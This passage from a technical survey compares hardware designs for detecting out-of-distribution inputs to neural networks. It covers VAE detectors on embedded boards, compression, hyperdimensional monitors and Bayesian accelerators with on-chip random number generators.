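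The detection model's score measures how unusual an input is, not how likely the main network is to fail. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) gives the example of a car driving from a town into the countryside, which may need no alarm even though the camera images change a great deal. A separate model is most useful when the designers know which changes are dangerous and can build the model to detect them.

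### How an autoencoder scores an input

Autoencoders can score images as well as power traces. The encoder f compresses the input x into a much shorter list of numbers, the code z = f(x), and the decoder g tries to rebuild the input from it, giving x̂ = g(z). The code is too short to hold everything, so the network has to exploit regularities in the training data. Inputs without them should have a large reconstruction error, which is the OOD score:

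S(x) = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each number in the code, instead of a single value. Training maximises the right-hand side of this inequality:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − β D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here p(x) is the probability of the input under the model. The first term on the right rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution q lies from a reference p, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight β is 1 in the standard version, and designers raise it to make individual code numbers respond to separate features of the image. For bell curves the divergence has a simple form:

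D = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

After training, D can serve as an OOD score by itself. The device then needs only the encoder.

The two scores can give conflicting results. Suppose each input is a pair of pixels, scaled so that 0 is average brightness. In familiar images, both pixels have nearly the same value, rarely outside the range −2 to 2. A simple VAE could use the pixels' average as its mean μ, a fixed variance of 0.25, and a decoder that copies μ into both pixels.

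| Input | μ | Rebuilt input | Reconstruction error | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), familiar | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| (2.5, −1.5), broken pattern | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 8 | 0.44 |
| (4.1, 3.9), far too bright | 4 | (4, 4) | 0.02 | 8.32 |

The reconstruction error reveals the broken pattern but misses the overexposed pair, which the network reconstructs as accurately as a familiar pair. The divergence reveals the overexposed pair but not the broken pattern.

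Real autoencoders also rebuild some unfamiliar images too well. Feng and colleagues cite earlier findings that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs misses most images of house numbers. Plain images are easy to rebuild whether or not they are familiar, so a model trained on one data set can miss images from a plainer one, even though a model trained on the plainer set easily detects images from the first.

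Fog and darkness make road scenes plainer, so they could cause this failure. Feng and colleagues correct for it by multiplying the error by the average complexity of the training images divided by the complexity of the new image. They measure complexity by the entropy of the pixel values. The correction would double the error for a foggy image with half the average complexity. It raised the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, by up to 8% for fog and darkness, but it did not help with the fog images in one of their two driving data sets.

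### Dropping the decoder on a small computer

Feng and colleagues found that scoring in the compressed space saves more than half the work in some cases. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a hobbyist computer, they compared a detector that rebuilds the image with two that use only encoders. One of these takes single images, and the other takes optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames, and processes horizontal and vertical motion separately. They timed the detectors in floating point on the Pi's processor, then in eight-bit form with an Edge TPU, a small Google USB accelerator.

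| Detector | Floating point on the Pi | Eight bits with the Edge TPU | Size, floating point → eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the image | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms | 101.0 → 25.5 MB |
| Encoder, single images | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 14.3 → 3.7 MB |
| Encoders, optical flow | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms | 8.7 → 2.4 MB |

The accelerator made the rebuilding detector slower. It could not run most of the decoder's layers, so intermediate results had to go back to the Pi over USB, and the transfer took longer than the accelerator saved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this detector because the conversion software did not support its pooling layers, and removing them made the network much larger. Still, transfer time can outweigh the accelerator's savings for any second model that it can run only in part.

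Computing the flow takes 31.7 of the optical-flow detector's remaining 58.3 milliseconds. This preprocessing runs on the Pi's own processor, so a faster accelerator would help little.

The motion detector also became less capable when it was adapted for the small board. The full version stacks six flows from seven consecutive frames. Its AUROC was 0.986 on held-out data from the same source as its training data and 0.980 on a different driving data set, an unusually small drop. But it took about half a second on the Pi, so Feng and colleagues deployed a less robust version that uses a single flow. Quantising this version to eight bits reduced its accuracy slightly further. They suspect this is partly because the integer outputs are converted back to real numbers to calculate the score.

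### Choosing the image size and the number of bits

Yuhas and colleagues developed a procedure for tuning such detectors and tested it on small robot cars that drive through a model town. Their first detector is a VAE with a raised β, which looks for rain and changes in brightness in four steps:

1. Encode the frame and keep the code numbers that respond most strongly to the chosen condition.
2. Compute the divergence D for those numbers.
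3. Compare D with the values from 3,240 familiar images to find how rare it is.
4. Combine the evidence from the last 20 frames, because weather and light rarely change from one frame to the next.

At 20 frames per second, that window covers one second. A weak signal may therefore need many frames to trigger a flag, so the delay is longer than the time to process one frame. A car at 100 km/h travels about half a metre in the 20 milliseconds saved on each frame, but 28 metres during a full window.

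The tuning starts with preprocessing. A genetic algorithm tries a handful of settings for image size, resizing method and colour, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. Yuhas and colleagues rated each setting by the harmonic mean of the detector's AUROCs for the different conditions, which penalises a detector that handles only one of them. With colour images of 26 × 26 pixels, for example, the detector had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, which is no better than chance, so its harmonic mean was only 0.62.

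The same procedure tuned an optical-flow detector for rain and snow. The table gives the harmonic means for the best setting in each size range and for the original designs.

| Detector and input | 32-bit floating point | Eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 29 × 29, grey | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| VAE, 86 × 86, grey | 0.813 | 0.834 |
| VAE, 212 × 212, grey | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| VAE, 224 × 224, colour (original) | 0.831 | 0.836 |
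| Optical flow, 48 × 64 | 0.942 | 0.904 |
| Optical flow, 96 × 128 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Optical flow, 120 × 160 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Optical flow, 120 × 160 (original) | 0.997 | 0.979 |

Shrinking the VAE's input from 150,528 values to 841, a factor of 179, lowers the eight-bit detector's score by only 0.019. For this task, shrinking the image offers by far the best trade-off between input size and accuracy. The optical-flow detector's accuracy drops more at its smallest input size, probably because fine movement disappears. It also loses accuracy at eight bits, where the VAE mostly gains.

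These winning settings suit artificial rain, snow and lighting because the search rated settings on images with those effects. A designer can't assume that a 29-pixel image keeps enough detail to reveal a scratched lens or an unfamiliar object. Yuhas and colleagues say that detectors of unfamiliar objects need separate tests.

Hardware limits can also force changes to the model. The Edge TPU does not support the leaky ReLU activation, which lets small negative values through. Ordinary ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the encoder could no longer output the logarithm of the variance, which is usually negative. Yuhas and colleagues had it output the variance itself, and the encoder's code then separated rain from brightness better than the original had. On another board, the VAE ran slower with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones in most arrangements, probably because converting between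 formats took time.

### Can the detector share a computer with the driving network?

The robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes messages between separate programs. Yuhas and colleagues tried three ways to schedule the detector: as a single-threaded program, as one program that draws on a pool of threads, and as a chain of programs that each handle one stage. In theory, the chain can process more frames per second because it can prepare one image while the encoder works on the previous one.

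A single program is the safer choice on boards this small, because in practice the chain took longer per frame for the VAE on every board and did not raise either detector's frame rate. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the boards had too little memory, so the programs kept waiting for data to move in and out of storage. The optical-flow detector's two encoders could run in parallel only on the CPU, since each board had one GPU or Edge TPU.

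A Jetson Nano ran the original optical-flow detector at 20 frames per second and the smallest eight-bit version at 40. A Raspberry Pi 4B ran the original at about 8. But Yuhas and colleagues timed the detector with no other workload on the Jetson, and Feng and colleagues' rate of 17 frames per second also assumes hardware dedicated to detection. Neither team measured the detector's speed when it shares a computer with the network it monitors, which is its intended use.

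When Feng and colleagues' detector runs at its top speed, optical flow alone keeps the Pi's processor busy 54% of the time, without counting the driving software. If the driving network also needs the Edge TPU, each model may have to wait for the other to finish. A detector that takes 27 milliseconds on the accelerator could then take 27 milliseconds plus the driving network's full run time. A separate accelerator for the detector avoids this wait, and a fixed schedule at least makes it predictable.

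### Removing layers and weights

A smaller detector leaves more room for the main network. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) combined quantisation with pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, and distillation, which trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the original. To choose the student's structure, they pruned half the weights, then removed the layer with the most zeros. They repeated this until accuracy fell below a limit, then pruned the last student that met the limit as far as they could.

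Bansal and colleagues first tested a VAE with about 17 million parameters, trained on dim and medium light, on detecting very bright scenes. Removing one layer left a student with 7 million parameters. Removing a convolutional layer instead left one with 400,000 and reduced the model from 67.4 to 1.6 megabytes. The larger student detected bright scenes better than the smaller one. Quantising the original to eight bits reduced it to about 18 megabytes, and quantisation-aware training gave a higher AUROC than the uncompressed network. Overall, they cut the VAE's run time by 38% with a 1% loss of AUROC. For an optical-flow detector, they cut run time by 20% on a GPU and 28% on a CPU, with the AUROC within 5% of the original.

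The speed gains come mainly from removing whole layers. Scattered zeros reduce storage, but an ordinary processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

Compression makes the VAE much worse at its training task and raises the divergence D, but detection can still work because it depends on the difference in D between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If D rises about equally for both, their ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The optical-flow detector still worked with only two of its four convolutional layers, but it failed at around 90% zeros because the encoder then gave nearly every input a similar code.

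When compression raises every score, a threshold set for the original network flags far more of the familiar inputs, a change the AUROC does not measure. The designer must reset the threshold after each round of compression, running the compressed network in the device's own arithmetic.

The compression procedure also needs OOD examples, although the VAE learns only from familiar data. It decides whether to keep or remove each layer by testing the detector on rain, snow or bright light, so the compressed detector may no longer recognise OOD conditions that nobody tested.

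In the brightness test, the uncompressed VAE had an AUROC of 0.852 for a change that a circuit could probably detect by averaging the pixels. Bansal and colleagues do not report how well a plain average works, but it could do very well, since a single pixel statistic detected altered contrast better than all of TERMon's features combined. A second network should have to beat such single-statistic checks to justify its space on a chip. The case for it is stronger with unusual motion, which no single pixel statistic captures.

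### Anomaly detectors that guard no other network

Many circuits described as outlier detectors work alone, finding unusual readings in places such as factories and weather stations, rather than protecting another network. Their speed and energy figures show how fast and efficient a small on-chip detector can be, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they would flag the inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong.

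In *Design and Implementation of an FPGA-Based DNN Architecture for Real-time Outlier Detection*, Mohamed and Cavallaro (2023) built a separate detection model for temperature sensors, using data from 23 stations at the Grand St Bernard pass in the Alps. The encoder of an autoencoder compresses the last 90 readings, which cover three hours, into a code. An LSTM, a network with memory, then predicts the next reading from that code. The circuit flags the actual reading if it is too far from the prediction. As with the VAE encoders, the finished device has no decoder.

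Both networks run on the same arithmetic units. Each unit takes one input value at a time, multiplies it by the relevant weights, and adds the products to running totals, so it can start before the whole input is ready. All layers share a single activation circuit. On a small FPGA board, the design takes 0.22 milliseconds per prediction and draws 94 milliwatts, so each prediction uses about 21 microjoules.

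The speed is wasted on this data, because a new reading arrives only every two minutes and the circuit could process half a million in that time. It would make more sense for a fast stream, such as motor vibration, or for a hub that serves thousands of sensors.

*Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs*, by Sobakinskikh and Bilokon (2026), deals with a faster stream, the prices of financial assets. They use transformers, networks that weigh every value in a sequence against every other. One version simplifies this step so that the computation grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square. They add artificial spikes to the prices and train the network with labels that mark them. The network therefore learns to classify spikes and may not recognise anomalies of other shapes. Recognising such unfamiliar anomalies is the central requirement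 for OOD detection.

### Hyperdimensional computing as a cheap second model

A second model doesn't have to be a neural network. Hyperdimensional computing represents each input as a very long vector, often of about 10,000 bits, and compares it with one stored vector per class. The usual steps for an image are:

1. **Encode.** Give each pixel position and each brightness level its own random vector. Combine the two vectors for every pixel with XOR, then take a majority vote at each bit position across all pixels.
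2. **Store.** Take another majority vote across the training images of each class.
3. **Compare.** Count the bits in which a new input's vector matches each class vector. The best match gives the class.
4. **Flag.** If even the best match is poor, treat the input as OOD.

With eight bits, three training images of one class might have the vectors 10110011, 10100010 and 00111010. A majority vote on each bit gives the class vector 10110010. A new input with the vector 10010010 matches it in seven bits, and one with 01110101 matches in only three. With a threshold of six matching bits, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second.

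Vectors used in practice are much longer because short ones often match by chance. Two random eight-bit vectors agree in four bits on average, and six or more is common. With 10,000 bits, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is only 50, so two unrelated vectors almost never agree in more than 52% of their bits. But unfamiliar images aren't random, and they may share a dark background or smooth edges with the training images. This makes their vectors more similar to those of the training images, so near-OOD inputs are hard to separate.

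Comparing vectors takes only XOR gates and counters, and ten class vectors of 10,000 bits each fit in 12.5 kilobytes. Encoding takes most of the computation. A digit image of 28 × 28 pixels needs 7.84 million one-bit XORs, although a circuit can do thousands of them at once.

*A Computing-in-Memory-based One-Class Hyperdimensional Computing Model for Outlier Detection* (Wang, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents IM-ODHD, an outlier-detection circuit that computes inside SRAM, the fast memory found on most chips. It stores a single vector representing normal data and flags inputs that differ too much from it. In simulation, the circuit processed test data at least 889 times as fast as a graphics processor running the same algorithm, and used 36.9 times less energy on average.

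Energy is power multiplied by time, so the two ratios imply that the circuit draws at least about 24 times as much power as the graphics processor while it runs. The ratios that Wang and colleagues give for training, 331.5 and 14.0, imply the same. A battery-powered device would have difficulty supplying that peak, unless the graphics processor's figure covers only part of its consumption. Graphics processors are also a weak baseline for small jobs, which leave most of the processor idle.

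IM-ODHD is a stand-alone detector, tested on six data sets from different fields. Two other methods use hyperdimensional vectors to monitor a classifier, but the classifiers are of different kinds:

| Method | What it monitors | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| IM-ODHD | The data itself | None |
| Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion | Activity in several layers | A neural network |
| SafeHDC | Inputs and hardware faults | A hyperdimensional classifier |

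Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average each channel in layer l of a neural network to get a vector vₗ. They multiply it by a fixed random matrix Pₗ to lengthen it, and add up the results from all layers:

y = Σ Pₗ vₗ

Each class vector is the sum of y over that class's training images. The OOD score is the angle between a new input's y and the nearest class vector. Wilson and colleagues found that combining layers detected OOD images about as well as the best single layer, and sometimes better. This helps because the designer can't know in advance which layer will be best. The method belongs with the activity monitors, since it needs access to the main network's hidden layers and the network has to run first.

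A chip may not need the long vectors. The matrices satisfy PₗᵀPₗ = I, so they preserve the angles between vectors from the same layer. Different random matrices produce nearly perpendicular vectors, so different layers barely interfere. Joining the short vectors end to end would therefore give almost the same final angle. For the 224 channels of TERMon's network, this would require storing 224 numbers per class instead of 10,000 and save 2.24 million multiplications per image. The shortcut follows from the formulas but is not part of the published method.

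*SafeHDC* (Roodsari, Meyers and Tahoori, 2026) monitors a classifier that is itself hyperdimensional. Its circuit flags noisy inputs, OOD inputs and hardware faults without retraining the classifier or adding delay. It uses two lookup tables and one register, compared with 2,335 lookup tables for TERMon's monitor. *SafeHDC* describes the circuit's detection accuracy as competitive, and in many situations the circuit caught up to 100% of hardware faults.

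SafeHDC's detection circuit uses two lookup tables, which can take in only about a dozen bits, so it must rely on results that the hyperdimensional classifier has already computed. The same detector beside a neural network would also need hardware for the encoding and the comparisons. Designers can therefore keep the added hardware this small only if they accept a hyperdimensional classifier as the main model. Recent hyperdimensional classifiers reach about 96% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 85% on clothing images.

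### Running two networks on one accelerator

If the second model is a neural network, its early layers often do much the same work as the main network's, such as finding edges and textures. An accelerator can compute these layers once and pass the result to both networks. In *GERALT*, Chen and Ray built such a design on an FPGA. It targets adversarial inputs (images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer) rather than OOD inputs in general.

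Chen and Ray's design speeds up an existing method called Feature Squeezing, which simplifies the image in different ways, for example by reducing the number of colours. Feature Squeezing runs the classifier on each version and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Running a large classifier three times is slow, so Chen and Ray use three small detection networks instead. The large classifier takes the intermediate results of one of these networks and runs only its own last layers.

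The layers of the two networks have to fit together. Chen and Ray tested this on traffic signs, using SqueezeNet as the small network and AlexNet, which is about 50 times larger, as the classifier. When they only resized SqueezeNet's results to suit AlexNet, accuracy was at best 76.6%, compared with 93.6% for AlexNet alone. When they changed the small network's structure so that the sizes matched, accuracy rose to 94.7%. A pair of larger networks gave a similar result: the combination reached 96.4%, and the classifier alone reached 96.1%.

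A reuse buffer on the chip holds the intermediate results, so they don't have to go to external memory. The classifier works on them while the detection networks continue. Chen and Ray divide the 64 groups of arithmetic units 63 to 1 so that detection and classification take equally long. The larger share presumably goes to the three detection networks, which have 21 weight buffers and also do the classifier's early work.

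GERALT ran more than three times as fast as standard accelerators such as Eyeriss and detected 94.8% of the attacks, slightly more than ordinary Feature Squeezing did. Part of the speedup comes from replacing a large network with small ones, which would save time on any hardware.

The detection rate can't be carried over to OOD inputs. Adversarial changes are fragile, so simplifying the image often removes them and changes the prediction. But an animal classifier may give a house number the same wrong label however much its colours are reduced. The hardware would still suit other pairs of networks. A VAE encoder could replace the detection networks if the classifier could share its early layers.

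Sharing those layers removes some of the advantages of a separate model. The designer can no longer add the detector to a finished network without retraining, and a fault in the shared layers can corrupt both the prediction and the check on it. The shared layers may also discard details that the detector needs. If training the classifier made them insensitive to brightness, the detector will have trouble detecting that the headlights have failed.

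## Can chips that sample random weights recognise unfamiliar inputs?

An accelerator can also check for unfamiliar inputs without a second model. It runs the same input several times with slightly different random weights and measures how much the answers vary. Familiar inputs should give nearly the same answer every time, because the training data leave little doubt about how to treat them. Unfamiliar inputs should give more varied answers. Engineers have built chips that generate the random weights using very little energy, but few teams have tested whether the variation separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

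### How to measure disagreement

A Bayesian neural network stores each weight as a probability distribution rather than a single value. The distribution is usually a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Ideally, σ is small where the training data determine a weight closely and larger where many values would fit equally well. For each run, the device draws a new value for every weight from its distribution. Dropout sampling, which Becktor and colleagues used, is a simpler approximation that keeps the weights fixed and switches off random neurons instead.

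Suppose the device makes R runs, and run r gives class y the probability pᵣ(y). The prediction is the average over the runs:

p̄(y) = (1/R) Σᵣ pᵣ(y)

Katti, Ruah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes2IMC*, use the entropy H of this average, called the predictive entropy, as the total uncertainty. They then subtract the average entropy of the individual runs. The difference is the mutual information:

I = H(p̄) − (1/R) Σᵣ H(pᵣ)

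The mutual information is zero if all the runs give the same probabilities, and it rises as those probabilities diverge. The table uses two classes and natural logarithms to show why the subtraction matters.

| Probabilities of the two classes in each run | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the runs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
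| Half the runs: 0.99 and 0.01; the other half: 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All runs: 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should produce the first row, and an unfamiliar image should produce the second. The average prediction is 50:50 in both rows, so their predictive entropy is the same, but their mutual information differs. A clear, familiar image produces the third row. An unfamiliar image also produces it if every run makes the same mistake, and then no measure of disagreement between runs can show that the image is unfamiliar.

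With too few runs, the device can miss rare disagreements among the random networks. If 5% of the possible networks would give a different answer, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing all of them, and 20 runs have a 36% chance. Computing the mutual information score also takes 210 logarithms for ten classes and 20 runs. A simpler circuit could count how many runs choose each class, but it would ignore differences in confidence.

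### Where the extra work comes from

A Bayesian layer needs more memory than an ordinary one, a supply of random numbers and repeated computation. An eight-bit mean and a four-bit standard deviation take 50% more storage than an eight-bit weight. A layer with 64 inputs and eight outputs has 512 weights, so 20 runs on a single input need 10,240 random numbers. In a conventional design, the device also has to write each new weight into memory before using it. *A 65 nm Bayesian Neural Network Accelerator with 360 fJ/Sample In-Word GRNG* (Enciso, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations suggesting that such a design uses more than six times as much energy per eight-bit operation as an ordinary network, even with compute-in-memory. Twenty runs would therefore use more than 120 times the energy of one run of an ordinary network.

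Designers can avoid much of this work by splitting each weight into a fixed part and a random part, w = μ + σε, where ε comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum of the inputs x then becomes

Σ xᵢμᵢ + Σ xᵢσᵢεᵢ

For example, if the inputs are 2 and 1, the means are 0.5 and −0.3, and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the first sum is 0.7 in every run. If the random numbers are 1 and −0.5, the second sum is 0.1 and the total is 0.8. If they are −1.2 and 0.5, the total is 0.56. The circuit needs to compute the first sum only once and never has to write a random weight into memory. The saving on the first sum applies fully only to the first Bayesian layer, because the inputs to later layers differ between runs.

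Another common way to reduce computation is to make only the last few layers Bayesian. The earlier layers, which usually do most of the computation, then run only once per input.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes a method that avoids sampling in the hidden layers by passing a mean and a variance through the network instead of random values. In the example above, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 2² × 0.1² + 1² × 0.2², or 0.08. After each nonlinear step, the method approximates the result with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. On embedded ARM processors, optimised code for this method ran several orders of magnitude faster than simple repeated sampling. However, the method needs special operations for every layer, and its results are approximate because it assumes bell curves throughout.

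### Generating the random numbers electronically

Digital generators usually start with a linear-feedback shift register, a chain of one-bit registers whose feedback produces a long sequence that looks random. Further arithmetic is needed to produce numbers that follow a bell curve. The Box–Muller method uses a logarithm, a square root and a cosine, while the Wallace method keeps a pool of bell-curve numbers and repeatedly mixes them by addition and subtraction.

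Enciso and colleagues list an FPGA design for each method. The Box–Muller design uses 5.4 picojoules per number, and the Wallace design uses 38.8. The accelerator with the Wallace generator used 80% of its FPGA's lookup tables and all its DSP blocks. Dropout needs only a yes-or-no decision per neuron, but an FPGA accelerator for dropout sampling still used 71% of the lookup tables and 97% of the DSP blocks. These percentages are for complete accelerators, so they don't show how much space the generators take.

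Enciso and colleagues' own chip puts a generator inside each memory word. It reduces the energy to 0.36 picojoules, or 360 femtojoules, per number, and they measured this on a manufactured 65-nanometre chip. The generator works as follows:

1. The circuit charges two tiny capacitors to the same voltage.
2. Both discharge through transistors that conduct so weakly that thermal noise noticeably affects the timing.
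3. One capacitor reaches a set voltage before the other. The time between the two events is the size of the random number, and the order gives its sign.
4. For that length of time, the memory cells holding σ draw current. The total charge is therefore proportional to σε, and the multiplication needs no separate circuit.

The chip produces 5.12 billion random numbers per second and occupies 0.45 square millimetres. Small manufacturing differences make one capacitor in each pair discharge faster on average, which would shift the weight's mean. To correct for this, the chip measures the offset, ε₀, once and stores μ − σε₀ instead of μ.

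In *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine*, Davis, Pei and colleagues (2026) use manufacturing differences between transistors as the source of randomness. Each generator has two banks of seven transistors. For every number, a shift register picks one transistor from each bank, giving 49 possible pairs, and the circuit compares how fast the two charge identical capacitors. A second set of transistors gives another number when the capacitors discharge. This chip was also manufactured and measured. It uses 16.3 femtojoules per number and produces 37.9 billion numbers per second.

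Davis and colleagues say the generator needs no calibration because the differences should average to zero. That holds across many generators, but seven transistors per bank are too few to guarantee it for each one. If the transistors vary independently, a generator's average will typically be off by about 0.4 of its standard deviation. In their simulations, an offset of about one standard deviation reduced accuracy by up to 14%, so the smaller offset may be tolerable for classification, but its effect on OOD detection is unknown.

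Temperature affects the two chips in opposite ways. Warming the 2025 chip from 28°C to 60°C made the spread of its random numbers 2.6 times as wide. Warming the 2026 chip from 23°C to 60°C narrowed the spread by about 30%. Without correction, heat would make the 2025 chip's runs disagree more, causing false alarms, and the 2026 chip's runs disagree less, causing missed detections. Both teams say that adjusting voltages or currents can compensate, and a detector with a fixed threshold needs that adjustment.

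A low-energy chip can still be slow. Davis and colleagues calculate that 20 runs of the three Bayesian layers in their skin-lesion classifier take 72 milliseconds, while a phone processor would run all the earlier layers in about 1.5 milliseconds. Sampling takes this long because the small prototype has to reuse the same circuit many times, so a larger chip would shorten it.

### Memory devices with natural randomness

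Some newer memory devices vary enough to supply the randomness needed to sample weights. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from simulations that use measurements of real devices.

Phase-change memory stores a value by melting or crystallising a small piece of material, and the resulting conductance never exactly matches the intended one. Katti and colleagues use this error as a source of randomness. Their weights are either +1 or −1, so each needs only one stored parameter, the probability p of being +1. They convert p to a threshold z such that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution falls below z with probability p. For p = 0.84, z is about 1. The array has 128 rows of stored thresholds and 16 rows of noise devices. To sample each weight, the circuit reads its threshold together with a randomly chosen noise device and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of their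 combined signal.

The simulation uses noise measured on more than 10,000 devices and includes drift, the gradual fall in conductance after programming. Without correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 20% in just over a day. Adjusting the length of the read pulses by a fixed formula restored accuracy for all 116 simulated days.

Memristors, whose resistance depends on earlier voltage pulses, can work in a similar way. Katti and colleagues describe a design that combines several memristors for each weight, which both store its value and supply the noise. However, the devices drift and need occasional reprogramming.

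Frequent writing is a greater problem for ferroelectric transistors, which store a value in the polarisation of a thin layer. Enciso, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG*, calculate that a generator that rewrote its devices for every number would wear out within 30 hours, even if each device could survive a trillion writes. Their design programs 16 transistors to random states once, then produces each number by switching on eight of them and adding their currents. Sums of many varied currents roughly follow a bell curve, even if the individual currents do not.

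Enciso and colleagues count 12,870 ways to choose eight transistors from 16. The selection circuit they describe can select at most 1,296 of these, which is still plenty for 20 runs. Its switches divide the 16 lines into four separate groups with two active lines in each, so there are six arrangements per group and 6⁴ = 1,296 in total.

The generators are projected to use 0.64 femtojoules per number, about 560 times less than the 2025 chip. This figure combines measurements of individual transistors with circuit simulation, and the complete accelerator has not been built. The generators account for only 0.4% of the projected energy of a complete calculation, so making them more efficient would save almost nothing. The converters that turn analogue results into digital ones account for 99%.

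Magnetic tunnel junctions have two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator, and their resistance depends on how the layers' magnetisations line up. Heat can make the magnetisation fluctuate, which gives another source of noise, but this noise does not follow a bell curve. Patel, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Bayesian neural networks are insensitive to the shape of the weight*, tested in simulation whether this matters. They trained networks with bell-curve weights, then replaced the noise with a model of measured junction noise or with a two-peaked distribution. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the predictions hardly changed in networks with wide enough layers, because each neuron adds up many random products and the sum approaches a bell curve.

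Junctions can also produce the yes-or-no decisions that dropout needs. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (2023) applies this idea to networks with one-bit weights. Spatial dropout switches off whole channels instead of single neurons, so it needs far fewer random decisions.

### Using light as the source of noise

Photonic hardware computes with light, and the brightness of some light sources fluctuates randomly. In *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that uses these fluctuations. An optical fibre emits light across a broad range of wavelengths, and modulators set its average brightness to represent the inputs. The light then passes through a 4 × 4 grid of phase-change cells, each of which multiplies an input by a stored weight by dimming the light. Combining the beams adds up the products.

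In chaotic light, the size of the fluctuations is proportional to the average brightness, so the mean and spread of a single pulse cannot be set independently. The researchers solve this by using nine pulses for each value. Putting all the light into one pulse gives a standard deviation of 0.47, while spreading the same amount over nine pulses reduces the standard deviation to 0.29 because the fluctuations partly cancel.

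The prototype measures four wavelengths at once, each at 17.6 billion pulses per second, for a published rate of 70.4 billion samples per second. Each value takes nine pulses, so the prototype produces about 7.8 billion complete values per second. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues compare their rate with 500 million samples per second for a magnetic design and 1 million for a memristor design. The experiment relied on laboratory equipment, including optical amplifiers, a waveform generator and a fast oscilloscope, so the prototype is far from a compact detector.

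A later photonic accelerator from the same group ran a Bayesian neural network from end to end. In *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks*, Borras, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights, to test whether the accelerator's measured limits would allow larger networks. The hardware adds its noise to the activations and can represent mean values only between −1 and 1, but in their sensitivity tests, noisy activations needed a range of at least ±2,100. Training was unstable until they extended the range in the simulation, though they could leave the other measured limits unchanged. The existing range would be enough if the hardware could add the noise to the weights instead and training took the limits into account.

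### Which designs have been tested on OOD inputs?

Four of these studies include OOD test results. Three are simulations, and the fourth ran part of the network on the photonic prototype.

| Study | Familiar images | OOD images | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katti and colleagues, *Bayes2IMC* | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AUROC close to that of the software version |
| Katti and colleagues, sampling only the last layers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | No loss compared with the software version |
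| Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues | Digits 0 to 8 | Digit 9 | Average mutual information 25.6 times as high for nines |
| Borras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | AUROC loss below 5% within stated hardware limits |

The second row comes from *Sparsity-Aware Optimization of In-Memory Bayesian Binary Neural Network Accelerators* by Katti, Al-Hashimi and Rajendran (2024). They found that most one-bit weights are almost certain to take the same value in every run, and the uncertain ones are concentrated in the last layers. Sampling only the last three of nine layers cut the projected energy from 1.51 to 0.17 millijoules per image. Packing the uncertain weights together reduced the projected chip area from 45 to 12 square centimetres, which is still very large for a chip.

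Both phase-change studies used ten runs and mutual information. They show that detection with imperfect memory devices can be as good as in software, but they give the AUROCs only in charts and set no threshold. Detecting CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 network is a hard near-OOD test, so the hardware could match the software and still detect poorly.

*Bayes2IMC* makes a misleading comparison with an ordinary network. Katti and colleagues give the ordinary network an AUROC of 0.5, equal to chance, because its mutual information is always zero. But nobody would use mutual information with a network that runs only once, and the natural alternative is its softmax score. That score had an AUROC of 0.75 when Meyers and colleagues tested a one-bit CIFAR-10 network with Tiny ImageNet. The *Bayes2IMC* experiment does not show how much ten runs add to such a single-pass score, which would be more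 useful to know.

The photonic test is closer to real hardware, but its main result compares averages, and a high average does not guarantee a high detection rate. Suppose 90 of 100 nines had a mutual information of 0.002, the same as familiar digits, and the other ten had 0.5. The average for nines would be 26 times that for familiar digits, yet a detector could catch only ten of them. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also plot the scores of individual images, which show a clear contrast, but they do not report a detection rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. The prototype performed the averaging steps between the network's layers.

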